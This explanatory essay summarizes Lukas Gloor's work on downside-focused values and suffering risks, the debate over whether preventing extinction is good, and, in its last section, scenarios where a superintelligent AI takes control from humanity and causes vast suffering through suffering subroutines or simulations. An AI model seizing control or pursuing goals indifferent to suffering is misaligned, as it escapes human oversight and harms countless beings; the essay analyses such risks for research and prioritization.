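# Lukas Gloor's "Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems" and which AI futures matter most

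## The question, two families of moral views, and four possible futures

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* is a long essay by Lukas Gloor on what people should do about the far future if their main moral concern is to prevent bad things. Gloor published it on the Effective Altruism Forum on January 31, 2018, and last updated the online text on July 8, 2021. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. In that movement, "cause prioritization" means comparing problems to decide which deserve money and working time first.

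Gloor worked with the Foundational Research Institute, a research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the talk behind the group's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel, speaking for the group, described its main focus as reducing risks of severe suffering in the far future. In September 2016, about sixteen months before the essay, Gloor and David Althaus had explained the group's complaint in its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that people in the wider debate talked as if humanity would either die out or build a utopia, and overlooked the futures in which it survives and things go badly.

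The 2018 essay draws practical conclusions from that complaint. People who care most about preventing bad things should work on making the worst futures less likely. Preventing human extinction from causes other than artificial intelligence (AI) is unpromising for them. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is probably good by their values if the people doing it take certain precautions.

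### Why the far future dominates the calculation

As far as anyone knows, suffering now exists only on Earth, in animal brains that run slowly compared with what computers might do. Gloor considers this fortunate but possibly temporary. If humans, their successors or their machines spread beyond Earth, the number of minds could grow by many orders of magnitude, and some such futures would contain astronomically more suffering than others. If present actions also have a reasonable chance of changing which future comes about, most of the expected effect of any action lies in the far future. Gloor adapts this argument from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who used it to support a focus on creating vast amounts of good. Gloor grants that work with reliable short-run benefits also has much in its favor.

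The second premise is the weaker one. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni discusses the cluelessness objection, which holds that the far future may depend so heavily on unpredictable factors that nobody can tell which present actions help. He answers that the world may enter a persistent state, one that lasts a very long time once it begins, such as control by an AI system with fixed goals. Someone who can nudge the world toward a safer persistent state only needs to forecast events up to the point when that state begins. This makes the forecast much shorter, but it still requires knowing which states are safer, which DiGiovanni concedes may be very hard.

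### What counts as an s-risk

Gloor calls the thing to avoid a suffering risk, or s-risk. The older definition, which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes from Daniel's 2017 talk, covered any outcome with suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering in Earth's history. The current definition covers "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The comparison includes only suffering that beings from Earth might influence.

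Gloor later gave two reasons for the change. Under the old wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes get headaches could count as an s-risk, because enough headaches add up to more suffering than all past suffering on Earth. Readers took the label to mean that someone ought to prevent that whole future, which nobody in the group had intended, and many found this off-putting. The old wording also included risks too minor to be a practical priority even for people who care only about suffering, which made s-risks in general look unimportant.

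The revised definition is also awkward, because whether an event counts as an s-risk depends on beliefs about unrelated events. If researchers conclude that a second, far worse catastrophe is more likely than they had thought, expected future suffering rises, and the first event may stop being an s-risk although nothing about it has changed. This is tolerable in a definition meant to pick out priorities, since priorities are relative too.

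### Two families of moral views

Gloor calls a moral view *downside-focused* if, given what people know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. "Bad things" here means states that are bad in themselves, so a missed opportunity for happiness does not count. An *upside-focused* view mainly recommends making very good futures more likely, such as a huge, flourishing civilization that lasts for an extremely long time. Most downside-focused views are forms of suffering-focused ethics, which gives special priority to reducing suffering, but Gloor also includes views on which the main evil is inequality or thwarted preferences.

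Upside-focused people tend to think that happiness and suffering are in some relevant sense symmetrical, and that downside-focused people would give up the existence of countless happy beings just to prevent suffering. Downside-focused people think upside-focused people are too willing to accept extreme suffering for the sake of a supposedly greater good.

Gloor lists commitments that may lead a person to the downside-focused side:

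- tranquilism, on which an experience is good to the extent that it is free of anything bothersome, and pleasure matters only as a means to that;
- versions of hedonism that weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness;
- prioritarianism and welfare-based egalitarianism, which give extra weight to those who are worst off;
- antifrustrationism, on which a frustrated preference is bad but creating a new preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing;
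- person-affecting views with an asymmetry, on which adding a miserable person to the world makes it worse and adding a happy one makes it no better;
- views that look beyond welfare and make the prevention of suffering or of rights violations central to what is good.

No commitment on the list determines by itself whether a view is upside-focused or downside-focused, because that depends on facts as well as values. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally, and Gloor classes them as upside-focused because he thinks the future offers more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If there were strong evidence that the future will be terrible and that nobody can make it happy, they would become downside-focused with the same values. Even someone who cares only about people already alive might be upside-focused, if technology could soon give those people vastly longer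 and happier lives at little risk.

An upside-focused view also doesn't require putting survival above everything else. *The basic case for better futures* approximates the expected value of the future as the probability of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. On that model, improving the future humanity would have if it survives is comparable in priority to improving the odds of survival.

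Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, offers a cleaner way to see how values and forecasts combine. Take a person's exchange rate, N, which is how many times more important it is to reduce bads than to increase goods. Then take the same person's optimism, E, the expected ratio of goods to bads in the future. If the future holds an expected amount B of bads, it holds E × B of goods, and its value to that person is

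E × B − N × B = B × (E − N).

The future is worth having, in expectation, when E, the ratio of expected good to expected bad, is larger than N, the exchange rate between them. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 will want to protect the future's existence if they expect a thousand times as much good as bad, but will be more drawn to changing what the future contains if they expect only ten times as much. Althaus adds that a real decision must also consider how tractable and neglected each problem is.

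Gloor draws the line between downside-focused and upside-focused views at an exchange rate of about 100, perhaps 1,000, meaning that a person considers reducing extreme suffering that many times more important than creating optimized happiness. He told a reader that his own guess was very roughly 100 and that he had mentioned 1,000 to be conservative. In Althaus's formula, leaving tractability aside, a line at 100 implies a forecast of about a hundred units of good for every unit of bad. Althaus and Gloor reported in their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio at a million to one, which the two thought far too high. The threshold depends on this forecast. If the ratio were a million to one, even a person with an exchange rate of 1,000 would be upside-focused, but if it were 10 to one, a person with an exchange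 rate of 20 would be downside-focused.

It also lacks a unit, because happiness and suffering come in no agreed quantities. "100 times more important" means little until someone specifies which happiness and which suffering. Althaus proposes asking people how many people a utopia would need to contain for them to create it, if 100 others in the same world would suffer extremely. On the simplest reading, an exchange rate of 100 corresponds to an answer of 10,000. But someone might demand many years of flourishing to make up for one minute of torture, and only an hour of flourishing to make up for a week of depression. No single exchange rate would describe that person's values. The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further in an essay summarized in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*. He argues that even the distinction between giving suffering extra weight and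 giving it equal weight rests on contested assumptions about measurement.

The most important comparison for the far future is between the best and worst possible experiences, and Gloor points out that presumably nobody has had either. Many people find on reflection that suffering is stronger than happiness. This might be because evolution kept great happiness rare, since an animal that could feel intense pleasure at will would stop looking after itself. In that case, technology might lift the limit. Or suffering may have an urgency that happiness would lack however much anyone improved it. Gloor leaves open which explanation is right.

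### Four futures

To show how the two families differ, Gloor describes four futures and stipulates that all of them last equally long.

- **Business as usual.** Things continue as they are, and all known suffering stays on Earth. Some people remain in extreme poverty, factory farms stay open, and most wild animals die before they can reproduce.
- **Astronomical suffering.** Space colonization produces a vast population. Nine tenths of its members live with medium-intensity suffering, one tenth suffer strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.
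- **Small paradise.** Suffering is gone and every sentient being is always happy, but civilization stays on Earth.
- **Astronomical paradise.** The same flourishing spreads across as many galaxies as possible.

Both families rank astronomical suffering last, but they differ in how far apart they place the four futures. Upside-focused people see the main gap between astronomical paradise and the other three, and many of them would not think a small paradise especially good. For downside-focused people, the main gap is between astronomical suffering and the rest. Moderate members of this family may still think an astronomical paradise much better than a small one, as long as they see a larger gap between business as usual and astronomical suffering. Strict members may even prefer the small paradise, because expanding it carries risks.

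Upside-focused and downside-focused views disagree more sharply about a flawed paradise, an immense civilization in which 99% of lives are happy and 1% are constant misery. Upside-focused people would rank it close to astronomical paradise. A moderately downside-focused person would put it near business as usual, and a strict one would move it well toward astronomical suffering. Gloor counts such a future as containing an s-risk, and adds that nearly everyone would gain from ending the misery without affecting the happiness.

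In Gloor's numerical example, business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a probability of 10%. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise. Another would lower the probability of astronomical suffering by one percentage point and raise the probability of business as usual by the same amount. Gloor doesn't say how much suffering or happiness these futures contain, so suppose that business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering and astronomical suffering contains 1,000,000, and that a small paradise contains 1 unit of happiness and an astronomical one contains 1,000,000. The happiness in business as usual is tiny on this scale and can be ignored.

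| Change | Expected suffering removed | Expected happiness added |
|---|---|---|
| All business as usual becomes small paradise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All business as usual becomes astronomical paradise | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Astronomical suffering falls from 10% to 9% | about 10,000 | 0 |

The single percentage point prevents about 100,000 times as much expected suffering as the whole paradise project. This ranking hardly depends on the assumed factor of a million. The percentage point prevents more whenever the astronomical suffering future contains more than 11 times the suffering of business as usual, since 0.01 × (11 − 1) = 0.1, and a civilization spread over many star systems would easily exceed that.

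The example implies, and the table shows, that if the paradise stays on Earth, a classical utilitarian should also choose the project that averts suffering, because 10,000 units of suffering outweigh a fraction of a unit of happiness. The two families of views disagree only when the paradise is astronomical. The utilitarian then prefers creating 100,000 units of happiness to averting 10,000 units of suffering, while a person with an exchange rate of 100 values the averted suffering at 1,000,000 and prefers that. With these numbers, the two projects tie at an exchange rate of about 10 because the paradise project shifts ten percentage points of probability and the other shifts one.

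### How likely are the best and worst futures?

A 10% chance of astronomical suffering is a stipulation, and Gloor thinks futures that bad are very rare. He still takes bad futures seriously because history shows many causes of large-scale suffering: Darwinian competition, failures of coordination, hatred of outsiders, indifference, war and sadism. Each particular route from these to an s-risk may be improbable, but there are many routes, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent risks of 1% each add up to a chance of nearly 10%. Gloor also takes little reassurance from the decades without a third world war. If the severity of disasters follows a power law, in which a few events do most of the damage, those decades reveal little about the extremes. However, the reasoning about many routes also applies to good outcomes.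 In the same 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor conceded that several of the processes that might accidentally create suffering might also accidentally create happiness.

Gloor estimates that a realistic version of astronomical paradise, which may contain some suffering but has close to the greatest possible amount of happiness, is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space colonization leads to much less happiness. Paradise therefore gets about 2.4% of the combined probability of the two groups. He initially judged it to be about 100 times less likely, but raised its probability in deference to people more optimistic than he is. He reasons informally that far more kinds of future fall short of utopia than reach it, and he doubts that humanity will overcome the competitive pressures that drive everyone toward results nobody wants.

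He also named developments that might raise the estimate, to 10% for example:

- a country eliminates poverty through redistribution, or achieves other large welfare gains, without really bad side effects;
- the technologically leading countries reach a highly consequential agreement on climate change or AI development;
- fertility trends point to a stable population at a sustainable level;
- many countries ban factory farming completely, especially for reasons other than economic ones;
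- a major jurisdiction bans or tightly restricts certain AI algorithms for fear of creating sentient minds;
- breakthroughs in AI alignment make most safety researchers, including the habitual pessimists, substantially more optimistic.

Gloor's later comment under the essay seems to clash with the 40-to-1 estimate. He wrote that very good outcomes look much more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilization would want to bring about the good ones, whereas the very bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He thought it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely.

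Both statements can be true because the estimate compares utopia with all colonized futures that have much less happiness, most of which are mixed or mediocre, while the comment compares it only with the few that are horrific. If about 244 of 10,000 colonized futures are utopias, as Gloor's estimate implies, and 10 of the others are as bad as astronomical suffering, then utopia is 40 times less likely than all the others combined but still 24 times more likely than the horrific ones. Similarly, in 2016 Althaus and Gloor expected more happiness than suffering overall, counting extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. But they thought that most of the happiness came from a few unlikely futures, so the median future was less likely to be positive than the average suggests.

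This is less reassuring for downside-focused readers than for upside-focused ones, because a rare future may still hold most of the expected suffering. In the illustration, 10 futures in 10,000 contain 1,000,000 units of suffering each. Averaged over all 10,000 futures, that comes to 1,000 units, a thousand times the suffering of business as usual.

### Is the distinction useful?

One commenter under the essay objected that the downside-focused family has too little in common to support any shared advice. The objection drew on the philosopher Toby Ord, who distinguished four kinds of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than promoting happiness. Ord (2013), in *Why I'm not a negative utilitarian*, argued against all of them. In the absolute kind, only suffering counts. In the lexical kind, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering.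 In the lexical threshold kind, some amount of suffering exists that no happiness can outweigh. In the weak kind, suffering simply counts for more, at some rate of exchange. (Knutsson (2016) replied that Ord's essay makes strong claims without adequate caveats and is a poor place to learn about these views.)

The commenter argued that a weak negative utilitarian will agree with a classical utilitarian about almost every state of affairs, and that both may want humanity to survive and settle the stars, whereas an absolute negative utilitarian might welcome the end of the world. The commenter therefore thought that grouping the two kinds of negative utilitarian together, apart from classical utilitarians, separated people who mostly agree and combined people who have little in common.

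Gloor answered that he sorts views by the projects they favor given the facts, and that for the far future there are two rough clusters. People who can expect a good future by their own standards will want to secure it and realize its potential. People whose values make vast amounts of good hard to achieve will want to reduce s-risks cooperatively. By this criterion, the absolute, lexical and threshold kinds are downside-focused. The weak kind is downside-focused only if its exchange rate is high enough to outweigh the greater ease of creating happiness, and some versions could fall into either cluster.

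That is a fair defense of the distinction as a practical tool, but the distinction can make a disagreement about forecasts look like a moral one. Gloor imagined two altruists who both consider creating happiness a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but only one of whom is hopeful about the future. He used the example to argue that neither should sabotage the other's work. It also shows that people with identical values can fall into different families because they expect different futures, a disagreement that evidence could in principle settle.

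In the later comment on probabilities, Gloor called the distinction crude and allowed that some plausible moral views might not fit on the spectrum at all. His earlier reply included a possible example, people who care little about creating new happy lives but a great deal about people already alive. They count as downside-focused, yet they give high priority to preventing extinction.

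## Why preventing extinction ranks low, and the objections

For people who mainly want to prevent astronomical suffering, anything that makes space colonization more likely also makes the worst futures more likely. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor bases his doubts about preventing extinction on this link. He separates s-risks by action, in which our civilization causes suffering on a cosmic scale, from s-risks by omission, in which it fails to prevent such suffering elsewhere. Extinction would end nearly all s-risks by action, because they depend on colonization. A civilization that stayed on Earth could in theory put all the energy it can get into computers running suffering minds, but doing the same around every reachable star would be far worse.

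Extinction would not reduce s-risks by omission, meaning distant suffering that humanity fails to relieve, and it would leave no one on Earth who might help. Gloor gives these risks little weight because the observable universe looks empty, so there is probably little distant suffering to relieve. Humanity could also relieve it only if compassionate values were securely in control of the future. He names one possible exception, in which a superintelligent AI with good values bargains with AIs elsewhere in the universe to reduce suffering there. Overall, he thinks downside-focused people have more to lose than gain from space colonization.

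The argument applies to catastrophes that would set technology back, perhaps permanently, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, because preventing them makes space colonization more likely. It doesn't apply in the same way to a misaligned superintelligence, which would advance technology and probably colonize space for its own purposes.

### Delay or prevention?

Most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors, who might rebuild and colonize space later. The delay would hardly matter, because galaxies last for billions of years. Gloor cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The remaining questions are how likely a catastrophe is to delay colonization rather than prevent it, and whether a rebuilt civilization would carry more or less s-risk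 than ours.

Gloor puts the chance of mere delay at about 80–93%. He thinks this looks high to many readers because experts who warn that a nuclear war could end civilization seldom add that some people would probably survive. The survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals, as well as metals already mined. Without cheap fossil fuels they would develop more slowly, but they would have plenty of time. When a commenter asked what else supported the estimate, Gloor said he was mostly deferring to people in effective altruism who had studied recovery. He had talked to several, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and said he felt least knowledgeable about this part of the essay.

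Gloor is less sure about the rebuilt civilization. He thinks it would more likely than not be worse than ours, but sees arguments on both sides. A slower recovery might spread power more evenly, which could make arms races either more or less likely. A society that took longer to reach our level of energy production might also have been civilized for longer by then, which could make it wiser or more conformist.

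Gloor tentatively concludes from these two answers that preventing these catastrophes raises s-risk by making colonization more likely, and that greater stability and better values don't fully offset the increase.

### How thin the margin is

The following calculation, which is not Gloor's, shows how much depends on his second answer. Let *r* be the probability that civilization recovers from a catastrophe and goes on to colonize space as it otherwise would have, and let *k* be the ratio of a rebuilt civilization's s-risk to ours. If expected future suffering is *S* without the catastrophe, it is *r* × *k* × *S* after it. Preventing the catastrophe therefore increases expected suffering only if *r* × *k* is less than 1.

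| Probability of recovery (*r*) | Prevention starts to reduce suffering when *k* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (certain extinction) | no value of *k* |
| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.93 | about 1.08 |

Gloor's range for recovery covers the last two rows. He also suspects that a rebuilt civilization would be worse, so his verdict holds only if it would be worse by less than 8% at his upper recovery estimate, or less than 25% at his lower one. Nobody can estimate the morals and politics of a post-collapse society that precisely. *k* is also an average over everything that society might become. If the society had a 90% chance of being as risky as ours and a 10% chance of being three times as risky, *k* would be 1.2, which would reverse the verdict at the upper recovery estimate but not at the lower one.

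Gloor is more confident in a related claim, that making recovery more likely would be bad by downside-focused standards if that were an intervention's only effect. The formula supports this, because raising *r* increases expected suffering for any fixed *k*. But real projects rarely have only that effect. One of Gloor's examples is work on alternative foods for use after a disaster, which might just speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A commenter replied that the main benefit of such foods is to make collapse less likely.

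Gloor also states that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make colonization 10–20% more likely. That follows from the recovery estimate only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of one were 10%, preventing it would make colonization only 0.7 to 2 percentage points more likely. The smaller increase doesn't change the condition on *r* × *k*, but it reduces the harm that side benefits have to outweigh. The side benefits Gloor mentions are that cooperation on nuclear and biological risks might carry over to AI, and that a calmer world might have fewer arms races. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, *r* at 0.80 and *k* at 1, prevention adds 2% of *S* to expected suffering, so the work would be good on balance if its side benefits cut s-risk by slightly more than 2%.

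Gloor's weaker conclusion, that work to prevent extinction is *unpromising* for downside-focused people, holds up better against these objections than the claim that it is harmful. Work whose effect might be slightly good or slightly bad is a poor choice for anyone who can work on s-risks directly.

### The case that prevention is positive

Later in 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that preventing extinction looks good from most moral views that judge actions by their consequences. The disagreement was friendly, with Brauner commenting on Gloor's draft and Gloor commenting on theirs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that a strongly "disvalue-focused" person (roughly Gloor's "downside-focused") has reason to dislike colonization even if the future contains much more good than bad. They then give three reasons why such a person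 might still want humanity to survive.

One objection is that space may not stay empty without us. Another species could evolve intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years left to life on Earth, or extraterrestrials could settle the region humans would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our considered values to overlap more with those of our descendants than with those of another intelligent species. Someone pessimistic about human colonization should then be even more pessimistic about colonization by another species, and should regard extinction as less of an improvement.

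In a critique of their essay, DiGiovanni reduces this to a condition. If *p* is the probability that others colonize space after human extinction, and *x* is how many times worse their colonization would be than ours, then extinction is the worse outcome for a pessimist only if *x* × *p* is greater than 1. If *p* is 25%, their colonization would have to be more than four times as bad as ours. Even this calculation favors the argument, because latecomers could reach less of space. Humans are the only available evidence about species that might colonize space, and they have both widened their moral concern and invented factory farming.

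DiGiovanni's condition applies to certain extinction. In the catastrophes Gloor discusses, humanity may recover, and other colonizers matter only if it doesn't. Expected suffering after such a catastrophe, in multiples of *S*, is therefore *r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *x*. At *r* = 0.80 and *k* = 1.2, the first term is 0.96, so if *p* × *x* were just over 0.2, the total would exceed 1 and prevention would be good. The possibility of other colonizers can therefore determine whether prevention is good when *k* is close to the threshold, even if *p* × *x* is far too low to make total extinction bad on these views.

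The next reason concerns s-risks by omission again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that later generations may discover that the universe is already full of things that matter morally. These generations might come to believe that basic physical processes have some form of experience, or find ways to influence distant parts of reality. For a rough estimate based on what they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance of such a discovery, after which future agents would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving what is bad. They also assume that agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones, such as cruelty. Expected spending on relief is then about 5% of altruistic resources, and spending on new harm is equivalent to 2.5%, so humanity would relieve twice as much harm as it creates.

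DiGiovanni accepts the other figures but thinks a ratio of 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume, since people who mean well may spread life, and suffering with it. At that ratio, new harm takes 10% of the resources and relief takes 4.5%. The two are equal at about 21 to 1, and no evidence settles whether the future ratio will be higher or lower than that. Another weakness of the estimate is that it counts harm that agents intend but not new suffering that they cause as a by-product of pursuing something else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves point out that some of the most discussed s-risks are by-products of this kind.

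Their remaining reason, which concerns *k*, is the strongest. Work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes, which are much more likely, and often makes the world more cooperative. They roughly estimate that averting those smaller catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of averting extinction. They draw on Nick Beckstead, who regards recent social progress as unusually promising by historical standards. Nobody understands its causes well, so nobody can count on it to resume after a collapse. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is less worried, and would treat a successful rebuilding as recovering most of what Earth could contribute morally.

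DiGiovanni agrees that preventing catastrophes that would damage global cooperation may be worthwhile even for suffering-focused people. But someone who wants more cooperation can promote it directly, and the people who are most efficient at preventing extinction probably won't be the ones who prevent the largest number of smaller catastrophes.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz end up closer to Gloor than their title suggests. For the most skeptical moral view they consider, they judge targeted work on extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral, with high uncertainty". They also quote other suffering-focused writers, who disagree with each other. The philosopher David Pearce stresses that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals. Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, once hoped that preventing catastrophes would be good by his values. He stopped supporting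 work on non-AI risks because some threats, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed too likely to kill everyone compared with their chance of only causing chaos. This corresponds to a lower *r* in the formula.

DiGiovanni considers Pearce's point about wild animals one of the best arguments for survival on a suffering-focused view, but doubts that humans would intervene by default, since conservationists and even many ethical vegans object to interfering with nature. He also argues that even a 0.0001% chance of humans spreading wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths would add one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation. That would cancel the gain from relieving all wild-animal suffering on Earth.

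DiGiovanni's other main objection is to the moral premise that Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly rely on, which is to add up happiness and subtract suffering. On that approach, a world of flawless, happy lives can be worse than a world with an enormous population in constant agony, provided the second also contains enough lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and DiGiovanni takes it as a reason to give suffering-focused views more weight than most people concerned with the far future do.

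Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, tried to score the arguments on whether human expansion would be good or bad. Depending on how he combined his scores, expansion came out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These are one person's judgments, but they don't depend on a suffering-focused premise, because Anthis gives a unit of good the same weight as a unit of bad. He too prefers improving the quality of the future to increasing its expected population.

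### Can later generations decide?

The option value argument appeals to people who are unsure about these questions. The argument is that if humanity survives, wiser descendants can work out whether colonization is good and refrain if it isn't, whereas extinction removes that choice for good. Gloor wrote the essay partly because well-informed effective altruists found this argument so persuasive. Some held that even a 1–20% credence in upside-focused views was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

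Gloor replies that the argument relies on good decision-makers, but if careful, compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the point with a made-up example that gives the value of colonization under two moral views and two kinds of future, all equally likely.

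| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decline to colonize |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The option raises the average value of colonization over the four cases from −3.75 to −1.25 units, but it does not reduce the loss of 100. To use the option, future agents would need good values, an accurate picture of what colonization would be like, and enough coordination to stop every group from leaving.

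Gloor gives option value some weight. A thoughtful civilization could still reduce some remaining risk, and its members might learn that s-risks by omission are larger than they now seem. If many people come to hold upside-focused views after long reflection, that may also be a sign that the future is going well by those views. He thinks these points raise the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit" and are highly relevant for anyone with substantial credence in upside-focused views.

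*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post from October 2023, collected statements of this reply by Gloor, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni adds that if groups settle space before humanity has reflected together, the distances between them may make later coordination very hard. A commenter went further, arguing that even a reflective humanity might choose to accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or to punish its enemies severely. That objection is hard to answer for someone whose values differ from most people's, because that person would be leaving the choice to others.

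### From the 2025 debate to the cluelessness dispute

From March 17 to 23, 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* debated whether additional effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilization, that therefore did not count as extinction, and most AI safety work counted as improving the future. Several participants found this confusing, though it matches Gloor's separation of AI from other risks.

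Tremlett (2025) gathered the participants' reasons in *Discussion Thread*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had advised Gloor on the extinction part of his essay, thought the literal extinction of Earth's intelligence was mostly a danger from future wars and not the main priority. Michael St. Jules saw no value in ensuring, for their own sake, that future beings exist. He argued that preventing extinction would help billions of people now alive, while an astronomical number of later beings could be better or worse off if civilization continues. A user named Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Toby Tremlett, who ran the thread, also doubted that anyone knows how to improve the far future, and noted that more moral views support preventing extinction than support any particular plan for shaping what follows.

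One participant wrote only "I genuinely have no idea", and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective. He had come to take the cluelessness objection much more seriously than in his beginner's guide. In *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), he summarized his argument that people are unaware of too many possible consequences to compare actions by their total effect on the world, and he invited critiques. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* followed on August 17–23, 2026. One entry argued that people can still recognize a duty not to impose foreseeable catastrophic harm on whoever lives in the future, without knowing the total effect of their actions. If DiGiovanni is right, neither side can justify its verdict on extinction with numbers for *r*, *k*, *p* and *x*, because factors nobody has thought of could outweigh all of them.

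### Why not raise the risk of extinction?

During the debate week, one participant said that the far future looks bad on average, and another asked why he didn't then work to make extinction more likely. He answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. St. Jules added that one can argue against funding extinction prevention without breaking those rules.

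Gloor and DiGiovanni both reject raising extinction risk. Gloor tells downside-focused altruists to look for cooperative ways to reduce suffering, since most people strongly want humanity to continue. He also thinks a person can give suffering high priority and still value survival. For example, morality may include duties to respect other people's life goals as well as care for those who suffer, or it may judge history as a whole and count a long record of discovery as good. Ord has argued that moral views not based on consequences should put special emphasis on preventing extinction. Gloor agrees that these views oppose extinction, but thinks many are still downside-focused, because they include a stronger duty to avoid causing great harm than to create great good.

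DiGiovanni also gives practical reasons against trying to cause extinction. Violent or disruptive acts would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, and uncertainty about ethics weighs against anything so extreme. An attempt could also cause a catastrophe that some people survive. Gloor estimates that at least four in five large nuclear or biological catastrophes would leave survivors to rebuild a civilization that he expects to be more dangerous than the present one.

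## Which AI futures could contain the most suffering

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor treats AI separately from other threats to human survival because an AI that took control from humanity would probably colonize space itself. His main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such a system's goals might be much more stable than people's goals or constitutions, and it might stay in control for millions or even billions of years. It would have a reason to expand whether it was pursuing a human utopia or something no human cares about, because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

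### The map and its warning

Gloor adapted his map of possible futures from one by Kaj Sotala, a co-author of his. Gloor's version starts from present-day civilization and branches toward extinction, utopia and various s-risks.

One large category consists of futures without a singleton, meaning a single agent or control structure that decides the future. Gloor concedes that the category is somewhat unnatural. It includes futures in which humans or their biological successors colonize space without superhuman AI, people use AI only as a tool or adviser, or AI systems compete with one another after humans have lost control.

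Other branches lead to a single superintelligence. If its goals have nothing to do with human values, it may cause suffering out of indifference. If its makers succeed in giving it human values, the outcome on the map is utopia. Gloor coined the term "aligned-ish AI" for all outcomes that alignment work makes more likely, from the very good ones researchers intend to the neutral or very bad ones they might reach by accident. He divides the accidental outcomes into a large group with about as much suffering as a typical unaligned AI would cause and a small group with far more.

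Gloor warns readers not to quote the map as "the likely future". He drew it to show what could go wrong, and some of its scenarios may be highly improbable. A balanced map would also show happy computer processes, technologies for extreme happiness, and an unaligned AI that trades with an aligned one and does good things. Gloor thinks it fairly likely that a future with an s-risk would also contain a lot of happiness.

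When a reader asked for probabilities, Gloor had no principled estimates and doubted that estimates would change many people's priorities. Someone strongly focused on suffering would act on quite a small chance of the worst scenarios, while someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would need a much larger chance.

### Suffering as a by-product

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe two ways an AI indifferent to suffering might cause an enormous amount of it while pursuing something else.

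One way an AI could cause suffering is by building workers that can suffer, called suffering subroutines. An AI with projects across many galaxies would need robots, or software agents inside larger systems. Pain evolved to guide animal behavior, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. If pain were also the most efficient way to direct artificial workers, an indifferent AI would build workers that feel it. Humans evolved empathy partly because they need others' cooperation, but an AI without rivals might have no use for empathy.

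These workers might feel little pleasure to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. An AI running a command economy might want its workers to avoid damage without accumulating resources of their own.

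The other route is through simulations, which Bostrom discusses as "mind crime". An AI might simulate people to study their psychology, then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence arises and whether to expect to meet other civilizations. If the simulation were detailed enough for its animals to feel, it would repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout Earth's history.

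Both routes depend largely on digital sentience, the ability of a computer process to feel anything. Gloor writes that most philosophers of mind think digital sentience is possible, so a credence of 5% or less is unlikely to be justified. He adds that even a credence that low would leave a great deal of expected suffering, because so many minds could exist. Even if computers cannot feel, an AI might use other materials that can produce consciousness, provided they served its goals.

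But even if digital sentience is possible, an AI might have no reason to create minds that suffer. Evolution could only modify existing animals, so its reliance on pain is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would choose when designing workers from scratch. David Pearce has argued that minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", differing degrees of pleasure with no suffering. Sotala and Gloor note that suffering workers would be less common if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model rather than a simple algorithm.

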